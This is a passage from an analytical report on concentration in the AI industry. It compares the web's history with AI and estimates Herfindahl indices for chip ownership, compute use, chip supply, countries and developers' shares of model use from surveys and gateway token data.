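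Benkler and Hindman disagree about how much moderately read sites matter. Benkler thought these sites passed ideas up to the popular ones, but neither link counts nor visits can show how often that happened. Hindman's household records are better evidence about audiences than links are, because a link shows only that one site's author thought another site worth mentioning.

### Traffic and links over time

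Labovitz, Iekel-Johnson and colleagues (2010), in *Internet Inter-Domain Traffic*, measured the data flowing between the separate networks that make up the internet from July 2007 to July 2009. They collected statistics from 110 operators, including cable companies, long-distance carriers and content providers, and estimated that these statistics covered more than a quarter of all such traffic. The 150 networks that sent the most traffic, 0.5 per cent of the total of about 30,000, accounted for 30 per cent of it in July 2007 and more than 50 per cent in July 2009.

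Google became the largest source of traffic, with about 5 per cent. Part of its growth came from moving traffic from YouTube, which it already owned, onto its own network, so some of the apparent consolidation was existing traffic that had moved between networks. On five consumer networks that the researchers examined more closely, file-sharing between users' own computers, which has no central supplier, fell from 40 per cent of traffic to less than 20 per cent. Meanwhile, streaming video from large sites was growing.

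Concentration of internet traffic was rising fast, but from a very low level. The published shares of the ten largest sources imply that HHI was no higher than 0.01 in July 2009, equivalent to at least 100 networks of equal size.

These figures measure data volume, so an hour of video counts for far more than a day of reading. They leave out traffic that stays within one operator's network. The sample was skewed towards large operators and North America. Three of the five researchers worked for Arbor Networks, which sold traffic-monitoring equipment of the kind they used.

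McCarthy, Gong and colleagues (2021) provide a longer record in *Evolution of diversity and dominance of companies in online activity*. They counted links to other websites in about 6 billion Reddit comments and nearly 12 billion tweets, a 1 per cent sample of public tweets. They credited each link to a domain, such as youtube.com, which usually belongs to one company.

| Platform | Period | Domains with at least one link in a month | Top ten domains' share of links |
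|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 2006–2019 | From about 1,000 to over 10,000 | From about 35% to 60% |
| Twitter | 2011–2019 | From 246,000 to 447,000 | From about 50% to 70% |

Participation and concentration rose together on both platforms, although concentration on Twitter fell for a time around 2014. Smaller sites can also get more attention even as their share of it falls. If the total number of links grows tenfold while the share going to sites outside the top ten drops from 65 to 40 per cent, those sites get about six times as many links as before.

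Much of the mass participation also takes place on the dominant sites. A link to a video counts towards YouTube's total whoever made the video, so a million amateur film-makers appear in the data as one domain. Benkler had noticed the same thing about Slashdot, a technology site that counted as one point on maps of the web but consisted of contributions from many users. One company has the power to rank or remove the videos that YouTube's many users upload.

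McCarthy and colleagues also report that new domains disappeared faster over time. Of the domains that first appeared on Reddit in 2006, just under 40 per cent were still getting links five years later, compared with just over 3 per cent of those that first appeared in 2015. They think this shows that the environment became more hostile to young companies. Their example is Cuil, a search engine that raised over $30 million and indexed more websites than Google, but reached only 0.2 per cent of search users in July 2008 and closed in 2010.

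The fall in survival is so steep that part of it may have another cause. As Reddit grew, its users probably linked to many more obscure pages that were never businesses, such as personal sites and local news stories, and one mention was enough to add a domain to the count. Links are also an imperfect measure of attention, because people rarely link to their bank and may recommend a television programme without posting its address.

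### Hits and niche products

Online shopping produced a similar argument. An online shop can list almost everything, including items that sell too slowly for a shop with limited shelves to stock. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Yu Hu and Michael Smith studied book sales on Amazon and stressed how much customers gained from obscure titles that ordinary bookshops did not carry. Anita Elberse of Harvard Business School studied music and video and found that customers still bought mostly hits.

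The two findings can both be true of the same shop. Suppose a bookshop stocks 100,000 titles, and the most popular tenth make 60 per cent of its sales. It moves online and expands to a million titles, and the 900,000 new niche titles take 30 per cent of sales. If sales of the original titles keep the same pattern, the share of the original top 10,000 falls from 60 to 42 per cent. But a tenth of the catalogue is now 100,000 titles, and the most popular tenth make at least 70 per cent of sales. The same sales therefore show dispersal when measured by a fixed number of bestsellers and concentration when measured by a fixed percentage of the catalogue.

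Shapiro, who writes the media business newsletter *The Mediator*, describes the same combination in entertainment. Audiences have spread across an almost unlimited supply of songs, shows and games, while stars on the scale of Taylor Swift have, if anything, become more powerful.

### Open protocols and closed services

Anyone can read the internet's technical standards for free and run a website or an email server without asking permission. Nottingham (2023), in *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards*, argues that this openness may be necessary to prevent centralisation but is not sufficient, and that attempts to decentralise one part of a system often move control to another. The document appeared in the official series that carries internet standards, but it represents Nottingham's own view.

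Email is Nottingham's clearest example. Its designers let any server exchange messages with any other, so that no company would be in charge. Then spam arrived, and the defences against it made a server much harder to run. Large providers also apply their own filters, and a small operator whose mail is filtered out has little recourse. Many people respond by handing their email to a big provider, so fewer organisations run email servers even though the protocol is as open as ever.

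Chat services became closed in a different way. XMPP is an open standard that lets people on one service message people on another, much as email does. Because companies adopt standards voluntarily, several of the largest services that used XMPP refused to connect to others. On the web, large social networks and marketplaces used open protocols to build services that customers found hard to leave.

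Competition can also disappear in the layers that an open layer depends on. Benkler was optimistic about publishing but more worried about the connections it relied on, citing a finding by the US communications regulator that 96 per cent of homes and small offices got broadband from their established local cable or telephone company. Nottingham raises a similar concern about cloud computing. A large cloud company has many data centres, so a single broken machine does little damage. But the data centres generally run the same software under the same management, so a shared fault can disrupt many websites at once. Customers are less exposed if they can switch to another provider or use two at the same time.

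### How far the precedent applies to AI

If AI develops as the web did, the numbers of models, applications and users will keep growing while the leading suppliers' share of use stays high or rises. The number of newcomers would then be a poor measure of concentration. Email's history also suggests looking for control outside the open part of the system. Anyone may be able to download a model's weights but still depend on a few cloud companies to run them, or on a few assistants to reach the public.

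Starting a blog takes an evening and a few pounds, which is why the web has so many tiny sites. Pre-training a base model costs vastly more, so there should be far fewer original models than websites, and their market could become more concentrated than the web's. The market for fine-tuned models may look more like blogging.

The cost of each request may make AI less concentrated than the web. A popular website can serve another million readers for almost nothing and cover the expense with advertising, but an AI company needs more computing power as its customers send more requests. If it runs short of chips, some customers will go to a rival. Customers who pay by the token also have a reason to give easy work to a cheaper model, whereas people save no money by using a worse search engine. Large suppliers may still have lower costs per request if they keep their chips busier, so the overall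 effect on concentration is uncertain.

Network effects, which draw people to a service because others use it, may also be weaker for AI models, as ICLE argues. Popularity could still help a developer in other ways. Programmers may write more tools for a widely used model, and *Engines that learn* (Hamdan-Livramento, Daly and colleagues, 2026) argues that the data that help digital technologies improve can also make it harder for competitors to enter. A developer that learns from its customers' requests could benefit from having more customers, even if they never interact with each other.

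Links on the web also last longer than most AI purchases. In Barabási and Albert's model, pages never lose links, so they keep every advantage they gain, whereas a business can easily move its API calls to another supplier. AI could therefore be as concentrated as the web at any moment but change leaders much more often, unless personal agents make switching harder.

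## Who owns AI computing power, and who uses it?

If control in AI settles outside the open parts of the supply chain, as it did with email, computing power is the obvious place to look for it. But the companies that use AI chips don't always own them. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, rent nearly all the chips they use.

Most of the public evidence comes from one research institute, Epoch AI. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) covers who owns the leading AI chips, and its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers which developers use them. Epoch AI publishes its data and sells no chips or computing power, although OpenAI paid it to create a mathematics benchmark.

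### Estimating who owns the chips

Hardly any company publishes how many AI chips it has, so Epoch AI estimates the numbers from chip sellers' reported revenue. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, discloses its data-centre revenue every quarter, and Epoch divides that by average prices to get a rough number of chips. It does the same for Google's own AI chips (TPUs), using the revenue of Broadcom, which produces them.

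The next step is to divide Nvidia's chips among the buyers. Nvidia has said several times that large cloud companies bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, but it doesn't give amounts for each company. Bloomberg analysts estimated that Microsoft accounted for 19 per cent of Nvidia's total revenue through January 2025, and the research firm Omdia estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024, compared with 224,000 for Meta. The institute averages these estimates and converts them into shares of data-centre revenue, so Microsoft's 19 per cent of total revenue becomes 21 per cent of data-centre revenue.

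It then checks the result against capital spending. If Meta had kept its 11 per cent share of Nvidia's data-centre sales in 2025, Nvidia's chips would have taken a shrinking part of Meta's capital budget while Meta was rushing to build for AI. That seemed wrong, so it raised the estimate to about 13 per cent. Chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves count as theirs, and all of Huawei's chips count as Chinese-owned.

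These inputs are all uncertain, so the last step is a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges. One draw might have Nvidia selling 12 million units of computing power outside China and Microsoft buying 20 per cent of them, which gives Microsoft 2.4 million. Another might have 13 million and 22 per cent, which gives 2.9 million. The headline figure is the median result, and the interval covers the middle 90 per cent. Two companies' intervals can overlap even if one is ahead in nearly every draw, because a low total for Nvidia lowers both companies' figures.

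The main weakness is that the analysts' shares mostly describe 2024, but Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power in 2025, so the ownership estimates for most of the stock depend on shares that the institute extrapolated. Among the large owners, Oracle's figure is the least certain, because it relies on a single outside estimate for 2024 and little earlier data.

### What an H100-equivalent misses

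Chips differ too much for a simple count to be useful, so Epoch AI divides each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of an Nvidia H100. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents (H100e).

H100e is a reasonable measure of arithmetic, but AI work also depends on memory and on how fast chips pass data to each other. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. A company with newer chips therefore probably has a larger share of the world's capacity to run agents than of its H100e. For Huawei's chips, H100e can overstate capacity, because their performance in practice may not match their rated speed.

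### Five owners

By the end of 2025, sellers had delivered AI chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million Nvidia H100s. According to Epoch AI, the five hyperscalers (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of that computing power, up from 63 per cent in the first quarter of 2024. Google owned about a quarter of the total.

The rise may be slightly exaggerated, because the data include Google's TPUs only from 2023, and the missing older ones would have made up a bigger part of the stock in early 2024 than of the much larger stock at the end of 2025. Evidence from more recent sales is mixed. In the quarter that ended in January 2026, Nvidia's growth came mainly from customers other than the hyperscalers, and the hyperscalers' share of its data-centre revenue slipped to slightly over 50 per cent. But Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that Broadcom's TPU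 shipments doubled between its second and third fiscal quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100e, though some TPUs may now go to outside buyers such as Anthropic.

The earlier bound, K ≤ HHI ≤ K + r × m, lets us estimate HHI without an exact share for every owner. Google's 5 million H100e are 25 per cent of the 20 million, and Meta's 2.3 million are 11.5 per cent. That leaves 34.5 per cent for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. Oracle accounted for around 7 or 8 per cent of Nvidia's AI chip sales in 2025, and Nvidia's chips are about two-thirds of the stock, so Oracle probably has about 5 per cent. Microsoft and Amazon then share 29.5 per cent. If they have equal amounts, the five squared shares add up to 0.122. If Microsoft has twice as much as Amazon, they add up to 0.127, so the split between the two has little effect on the estimate.

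Owners outside the five hold the other 29 per cent. If none of them is bigger than Oracle, they add at most 0.29 × 0.05 ≈ 0.015 to the HHI. The HHI for ownership is therefore between 0.12 and 0.14, about the same as if seven or eight owners held equal shares.

The upper limit assumes that no other owner is bigger than Oracle. No single Chinese company can be, because all of them together own just over 5 per cent. xAI's two data centres in Memphis, Tennessee, held about 550,000 H100e, or less than 3 per cent. The institute gives no full breakdown of the remaining owners, but even if one of them had 10 per cent, the upper limit would rise only to about 0.16.

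Ownership also has a looser meaning in these data than in a company's accounts. Each data centre counts as belonging to the technology company that controls it, although outside investors own part of some of xAI's data centres, for example, and other data centres serve as collateral for loans.

### Five users

OpenAI is the only leading developer that has disclosed its computing capacity over time. It reported 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre power at the end of 2025, up from 0.2 gigawatts two years earlier. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts the 2025 figure to 1.74 million H100e, assuming that OpenAI's chips match the mix Nvidia was selling as OpenAI expanded. A second method, based on the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025, gives 1.64 million.

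The evidence on Anthropic is weaker. OpenAI told its investors in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, but OpenAI had an obvious reason to understate a rival's capacity. Anthropic reportedly spent 42 per cent as much as OpenAI, which suggests an even lower figure of about 730,000 H100e if it paid the same prices. But Anthropic also uses cheaper chips designed by Amazon and Google. A single Amazon campus in Indiana held about 470,000 H100e for it, and it rented many more elsewhere, so a total of over a million is plausible.

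The computing power used by Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs is the hardest to estimate, because their parent companies don't disclose how they divide their many chips among AI research, cloud customers and the systems that choose which adverts and posts people see.

| Developer, December 2025 | Median (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) | Share if 16m operate | Share if 12m operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
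| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 10.9% | 14.5% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 9.9% | 13.2% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7.4% | 9.9% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6.2% | 8.3% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 3.8% | 5.1% |
| All five | 6,127,000 | | 38% | 51% |

The last two columns are needed because a chip can count as sold months before anyone switches it on. Nvidia may book the sale when it delivers to a server manufacturer, which still has to build the server and ship it to a data centre. About 16 million of the 20 million H100e were operating at the end of 2025 if the lag from sale to use is three months, or about 12 million if it is six months.

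Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concluded in May that the five developers together probably used less than half of the world's operating AI computing power. With the medians published in September, this is still true with a three-month lag but narrowly false with a six-month lag. The shorter lag seems more likely because CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it was down to weeks. However, if all five developers were at the top of their intervals, they would have 55 per cent of the 16 million.

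The rest of the world's AI chips do less well-known work. They rank posts and adverts, run open-weight models, serve smaller developers, generate video, and support research in biology and robotics.

### Use is less concentrated than ownership

If the total is 16 million H100e, the five developers' squared shares add up to 0.033. The users of the other 62 per cent are unobserved. If none of them is larger than OpenAI, whose share is 0.109, they can add at most 0.62 × 0.109 ≈ 0.067. The HHI for use is therefore between 0.03 and 0.10.

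The range is wide because so much is unobserved, but the top of it is unlikely. HHI would be that high only if there were five or six more users as large as OpenAI. Epoch AI believes that the five developers it tracks had the most computing power of any AI developers in 2025 and 2026. If no other user was larger than SpaceXAI, HHI would be at most about 0.06.

The ownership figure counts chips sold, while the figure for use counts chips operating. Using all 20 million H100e sold as the total for both lowers the range for use to 0.02–0.08, so the different totals don't explain why use looks less concentrated. The six-month lag raises the range for use to 0.06–0.13, which just overlaps with the range for ownership.

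The definition of a user matters too. The figures count DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs separately from the rest of their parent companies, but Google also runs chips for search and advertising, and Meta runs them for its feeds. If Google used 2.5 million H100e in total for its own purposes and Meta used 2 million, the five squared shares would add up to 0.06. The upper limit would be about 0.11 if no other user was larger than OpenAI, and 0.14 if one could have been as large as Google. Counting whole companies narrows the gap between use and ownership, and could close it.

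### Renting separates ownership from control

Under a cloud contract, the customer decides what to run on a chip until the contract ends, and the owner decides who can rent it afterwards and at what price.

In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, one of xAI's Memphis data centres, and part of its neighbour, Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 holds about 300,000 H100e. The rental doesn't change the ownership data, because SpaceX, which had acquired xAI, still owns the chips. In the data on use, moving 300,000 H100e from xAI to Anthropic would halve xAI's December 2025 total, raise Anthropic's by a quarter, and increase the sum of the five squared shares from 0.033 to 0.035. Anthropic now trains and runs its models on chips that xAI, a competitor, bought for itself, but SpaceX could take them back when the contract ends.

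Long contracts make renting more like owning. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) adds up signed contracts for AI computing power and finds $730 billion from OpenAI and $672 billion from Anthropic. About $442 billion of Anthropic's total is non-cancelable, including deals with Google, Amazon and Microsoft under which it must pay a minimum whether or not it uses the chips. Anthropic can end its deals with those three if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix the breach.

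The buyers' shares of these contracts give an HHI of about 0.40, far above the HHI for present use. But AIStockWire is a small tracking site that counts some deals at their maximum value, and the contracts leave out the data centres that Google and Meta build for themselves. The figure therefore measures concentration in the rental market and is weak evidence about computing power as a whole.

Owners can also depend on tenants. All of Oracle's roughly $300 billion in the tracker comes from OpenAI, so Oracle would be in serious trouble if OpenAI could not pay.

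### Could two developers absorb most of the supply?

In its May 2026 article, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of operating computing power at the end of 2025, and worked out what would happen if they kept growing faster than everyone else. Suppose they start with 20 per cent and quadruple their computing power each year, while the world's total triples. Their share is then multiplied by 4/3 every year:

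share after t years = 20% × (4/3)^t

It reaches about 41 per cent after two and a half years and 84 per cent after five. If the two developers each used 40 per cent of computing power, the HHI for use would be at least 0.32, even if the same five hyperscalers still owned most of the chips.

Small changes in the growth rates make a large difference to the two developers' share. If their computing power grew 3.3-fold a year instead of fourfold, they would have only about 32 per cent of the world's total after five years. If it kept quadrupling but the world's total grew 2.5-fold a year, they would pass half in two years. The second case is plausible because *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that trend continued, the total stock would approach the same growth rate.

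Spending so far fits the projection. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that OpenAI's spending is tripling each year. Computing power should grow faster than spending, because chips get cheaper for the same performance.

The trend can't continue indefinitely, because once the two developers are using most of the chips, their computing power can grow only as fast as chip production. Sustaining fourfold growth would then require the industry to more than double its capital spending every year, from a level already approaching $1 trillion. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, argues from Anthropic's case that money is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle, but this claim covers the next few years at most.

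### Chip design and manufacture

The supply of chips is much more concentrated than their ownership. Nvidia had sold over 13 million of the 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, or about 65 per cent. Google's TPUs made up almost 4 million, or about 20 per cent. Amazon had deployed 1.4 million of its Trainium2 chips by early 2026, equivalent to about 0.9 million H100e. The HHI for chip design is therefore about 0.47, close to the 0.5 that two equal-sized designers would give.

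Most buyers had even less choice, because Google and Amazon kept nearly all of their chips in their own data centres, where others could rent but not buy them. Excluding those chips, Nvidia's share rises to about 86 per cent. This could change as Google's chips, called TPUs, go on sale to outside customers. In its third fiscal quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped TPUs with the computing power of 2 million H100s, which was about a quarter of all new computing power if total sales followed their trend.

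These rival designers mostly rely on one manufacturer, the Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes the processors for Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD. Huawei is the main exception. Chinese companies own just over 5 per cent of the stock, including some Nvidia chips, so Huawei's chips must be less than about 5 per cent of it. TSMC therefore made roughly 95 per cent or more, which puts HHI for manufacture above 0.9. Its share of all contract chip-making, which includes chips for phones and cars, is lower. A long stoppage at TSMC would hold back nearly every company in the ownership data at once, however evenly they divided the chips.

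### Private, public and national shares

Governments and universities once owned most of the largest AI machines. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) compiled data on 500 systems for *Trends in AI Supercomputers* and found that companies' share of the systems' total computing power rose from about 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025. The data covered only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total and would not include secret government systems. Public bodies can also rent from cloud companies, so they may use a larger share of computing power than they own.

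AI computing power is also concentrated by country. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. If no other country has more than China, these shares give an HHI by country of between 0.53 and 0.55. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same research, puts the American share of new computing power at 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number, but it relies more on weaker ones.

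China's 10 per cent is a share by location, drawn largely from customs records, while the 5 per cent given earlier is a share by ownership. The ownership figure also leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates on its *Geopolitics of AI* page that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e were smuggled into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Adding the median would raise Chinese companies' ownership share to between 8 and 9 per cent, and adding the highest estimate would raise it to about 13 per cent.

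Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) say in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. They write for SemiAnalysis, which sells research on the chip industry, and their count extends past the end of 2025. Depending on the mix of chips, 1.5 gigawatts would be roughly 1 to 1.8 million H100e, which is near the top of the other range or above it.

China's share in both counts excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, a practice American export rules generally allow. If a Chinese developer rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia from an American cloud company, the chips count towards Malaysia's share by location and the American company's share by ownership. They would count towards China's share only in a count by user.

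## What share of AI model use does each developer have?

Data on computing power don't show whose models people use, because a developer with many chips can still have few customers. Ranking developers by use requires a measure that applies to all of them, but every obvious candidate leaves out a large part of the market. In *Market Share Analysis for Closed-Weight and Open-Weight AI Models*, Thomas (2026) examines revenue, token volume, downloads and web traffic, and finds none of them sufficient, because people use models in so many ways that comparable data for the whole market are hard to find.

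The *Network Law Review* published the article in November 2026 in a special issue prepared with ICLE, which is sceptical of early antitrust intervention in AI. But the missing data make it as hard to show that a developer lacks a dominant share as to show that it has one.

### Downloads and paid requests

Download counts don't measure how much people use a model, so they can't be added to counts of paid requests. Suppose a hospital group downloads an open-weight model once and processes billions of tokens with it on its own servers, while a law firm sends two million paid requests to a closed model. Nobody outside the hospital group can convert its download into a comparable number of requests, because the model's developer doesn't receive usage data from private servers.

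The two counts can also overlap. A hosting company may download a model's weights once and sell access to thousands of customers, so the download and the paid requests reflect the same use. It isn't obvious whether this use belongs in the developer's share or the host's, because the developer made the model, but the host collects the money and can cut customers off.

Anyone calculating shares must first decide whether downloading a model and buying inference belong to the same market, which Thomas treats as a question of market definition. A bank with spare chips may see the two as alternatives and switch when the price of one rises, but a start-up with five employees and no chips can't easily switch.

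Download counts, such as those in *The ATOM Report* (2026), are still useful for comparing open-weight developers with each other. Web traffic data include visits to chatbot sites but miss requests that arrive through an API, such as a tenant's question about a lease to a small firm's AI legal assistant.

### Revenue and surveys of spending

Revenue is measured in a single unit, but estimates of the total vary widely. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* compares four widely cited figures for business AI revenue published in 2025 and finds that the largest is 40 times the smallest. One figure is $37 billion, for American companies' spending on generative AI. Another is $100–135 billion worldwide, the sum of the annual revenue rates that AI suppliers had disclosed. A developer with revenue of $10 billion would have 27 per cent of the first total but 7 to 10 per cent of the second.

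Adding up suppliers' revenue can also count the same money twice. If a coding start-up earns 100 from its customers and pays 60 of that to a model developer, the two companies' revenues add up to 160, though customers spent only 100. Companies also often calculate annual revenue rates by multiplying the latest month's revenue by twelve, which overstates what a growing company earned over the past year. If monthly revenue rises steadily from 1 to 3 over a year, the company has earned about 24, but its annual rate at the end is 36.

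Company filings give more reliable totals but seldom report model use separately. A developer's revenue may combine chatbot subscriptions with API sales, and a company like Google also earns money from its models through cloud contracts and office software. Many analysts therefore rely on surveys of what businesses buy.

The claim that three companies hold 88 per cent of business spending on AI models comes from one such survey, in the December 2025 edition of *The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures (2025). It gives Anthropic 40 per cent, OpenAI 27 per cent and Google 21 per cent. Menlo has invested substantially in Anthropic over several funding rounds, according to TechBriefly's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in enterprise AI market* (2025). Menlo's report marks Anthropic's name with an asterisk.

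About four months earlier, Menlo Ventures' *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (2025) had given the same three companies 32, 25 and 20 per cent, or 77 per cent together. The earlier shares measured use and the later ones measured spending, so the difference of 11 percentage points between the totals does not show how much the market concentrated. The mid-year figures came from 150 technical decision-makers and, according to heise online's *Changing of the guard*, covered larger American companies and financially successful AI start-ups, but not consumer products.

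A survey by another venture capital firm, a16z, found a different leader at about the same time. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* gives OpenAI about 56 per cent of spending, twice its share in Menlo's report. a16z has invested in OpenAI, so each survey gave the largest share to a company that the firm behind it had invested in.

This doesn't prove bias, because the two firms asked different people. EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality* describes a16z's sample as 100 chief information officers from the Forbes Global 2000, a list of the world's largest public companies. Menlo's mid-year sample included start-ups that build products on top of models, and they may well choose differently from an insurer or a carmaker. a16z's sample is also small. Even if it had been random, the finding that 44 per cent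 of the companies used Anthropic's models in production would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

The surveys agree much more closely on the three leaders' combined share. a16z's respondents expected OpenAI to have 53 per cent of the market in 2026, and Anthropic and Google 18 per cent each, a total of 89 per cent. Using the same bounds as before, Menlo's shares give an HHI of 0.28–0.29, and the shares a16z's respondents expected give 0.35–0.36. Either HHI would indicate a highly concentrated market under the American merger guidelines.

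Payment records don't depend on what managers remember or choose to disclose. Ramp, which handles business expenses, tracks its customers' spending on AI tokens and subscriptions. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic and OpenAI still dominated American businesses' purchases in these data, but that there was at least a minor shift towards other suppliers. Ramp's customers aren't a random sample of American businesses, and its records can't show the use of models that companies downloaded for free.

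### Three gateways and their customers

The most detailed figures come from gateways, services that pass a program's requests to whichever model the customer chooses, so a business can use many developers' models through one account. A gateway's operator can count every token that passes through it, but can't see usage that customers buy directly from developers.

OpenRouter runs the best-known gateway. Sacra's *AI Gateway Market Splits Into Three* describes its typical customer as a developer who wants the cheapest useful model from a very large selection. According to Tunguz (2025), a venture capitalist, open-weight models' share of OpenRouter's tokens stayed at around 22 to 25 per cent for most of 2025, briefly reaching 35 per cent. Tunguz put the share at 69 per cent by June 2026, counting only tokens from models identified as open or closed. NeuronFeed's *Open-weight AI models capture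 majority of production tokens*, which summarises a report by Mozilla, adds that the seven models with the most tokens on OpenRouter were all open-weight. Tunguz cautions that OpenRouter is only part of the AI economy. Its customers can change models quickly and compare prices every day, so a cheap new model probably gains share there sooner than elsewhere.

Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, runs a gateway used mostly by teams that already build on its platform. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reports that open-weight models' share of tokens rose from 11 per cent in April to 29 per cent in June. The share reached 56 per cent in August, according to Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026). The index published in October put it above 70 per cent, according to heise online's *Vercel-Index*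 (2026).

Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) considers Vercel's data strong evidence that developers' interest in open-weight models has turned into production use. But the gains were uneven. Only about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers had an open-weight model in production in June, so a minority of customers can account for much of the growth.

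In its figures for tokens and spending, Vercel counts use as open-weight only if the model comes from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot or Z.ai, four Chinese developers that serve their own models. It doesn't count use of OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS or Alibaba's Qwen as open-weight, so the true share is probably higher. Vercel also sometimes revises its figures for earlier months, and Kitson gives the share for April as 13 per cent instead of 11.

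Databricks, which sells data and AI services to large organisations, publishes an index based on the traffic of thousands of companies on its own gateway. *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026) reports that open-weight models' share of tokens rose from 7.3 per cent in July 2026 to 30.9 per cent in November. This split covers only models that Databricks hosts itself. It omits tokens from closed models that companies call on the developers' own servers, which could make open-weight models look more popular than they are.

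Blake also reports that Anthropic had 61.5 per cent of closed-model tokens on Databricks. Multiplying this by closed models' share of all tokens, about 69 per cent, would not give Anthropic's share of the total, because the Anthropic figure includes traffic to outside suppliers and the 69 per cent doesn't.

All three companies benefit when customers believe they should mix models, because a gateway is of little use to a business that buys everything from one developer. Databricks also published an article in November 2026 that recommends open-weight models on its platform. These interests are a reason for caution about how the companies present their data, but they don't explain why the open-weight share is so much lower on Databricks than on the other two gateways. Differences between the gateways' customers probably explain that gap.

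Tokens have their own weaknesses as a measure. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 used about twelve times as many tokens per request as its predecessor, because customers gave it long tasks to carry out as an agent. Moonshot's share of tokens could therefore have grown even if it had received fewer requests. Counting requests can produce very different results. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* (2026) found that the most common model in customers' request records for March 2026 was OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was almost two years old. Datadog sells software that monitors applications, and many of its customers may have had no reason to replace a model that worked.

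### Turning tokens into dollars

Open-weight models can process most of the tokens and still earn little of the money, because they are much cheaper. Let w be their share of tokens and p their average price as a fraction of the closed models' price. Their share of spending is then

w × p / (w × p + 1 − w)

Suppose open-weight models account for 56 per cent of tokens and cost a tenth as much per token as closed models. If the price of a closed-model token is 1 unit, then for every 100 tokens customers pay 56 × 0.1 = 5.6 units for open-weight models and 44 × 1 = 44 units for closed ones. Open-weight models' share of spending is 5.6 / 49.6, or about 11 per cent.

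The share on Vercel's gateway in August was 14 per cent. From this, Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*, calculates that a token from a closed model cost about 7.8 times as much as a token from an open-weight one. The same calculation for earlier months gives different ratios.

| Month (2026) | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending | Closed price relative to open-weight price |
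|---|---|---|---|
| June | 29% | Just under 4% | About 10 times |
| July | 36% | 8.6% | 6.0 times |
| August | 56% | 14% | 7.8 times |

These ratios depend on both which models people chose and what each model cost. In July, customers adopted Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.2, which cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models. That raised the average price of open-weight tokens and narrowed the gap.

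At August's ratio, open-weight models would need 89 per cent of tokens to get half of the spending. With 70 per cent of tokens, they would get about 23 per cent of the spending.

Vercel calculates "spending" by valuing every request at the developer's published price, and Databricks does much the same. Large customers often negotiate discounts, so the amount they paid, and the developers' revenue from this traffic, could be lower. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own chips doesn't appear in either column, although it may spend a lot on electricity and equipment.

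The market also looks more concentrated when developers' shares are measured by spending rather than tokens. In July, Anthropic had 29.8 per cent of tokens on Vercel's gateway, DeepSeek about 25 per cent, OpenAI 12.8 per cent and Google 10.7 per cent. None of the remaining developers had a larger share than Google, so the HHI for tokens was between 0.18 and 0.20, about the same as for five equal developers. Anthropic's share of spending was 65.1 per cent, which alone puts the HHI for spending above 0.42.

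Databricks' figures show a smaller difference between share of spending and share of tokens. In early November, Anthropic had 70.1 per cent of spending on closed models and 61.5 per cent of closed-model tokens, which implies that its tokens cost about one and a half times as much on average as those of other closed models. Both figures exclude DeepSeek and other cheap open-weight models, which is one reason the two shares are close.

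### The use that gateways miss

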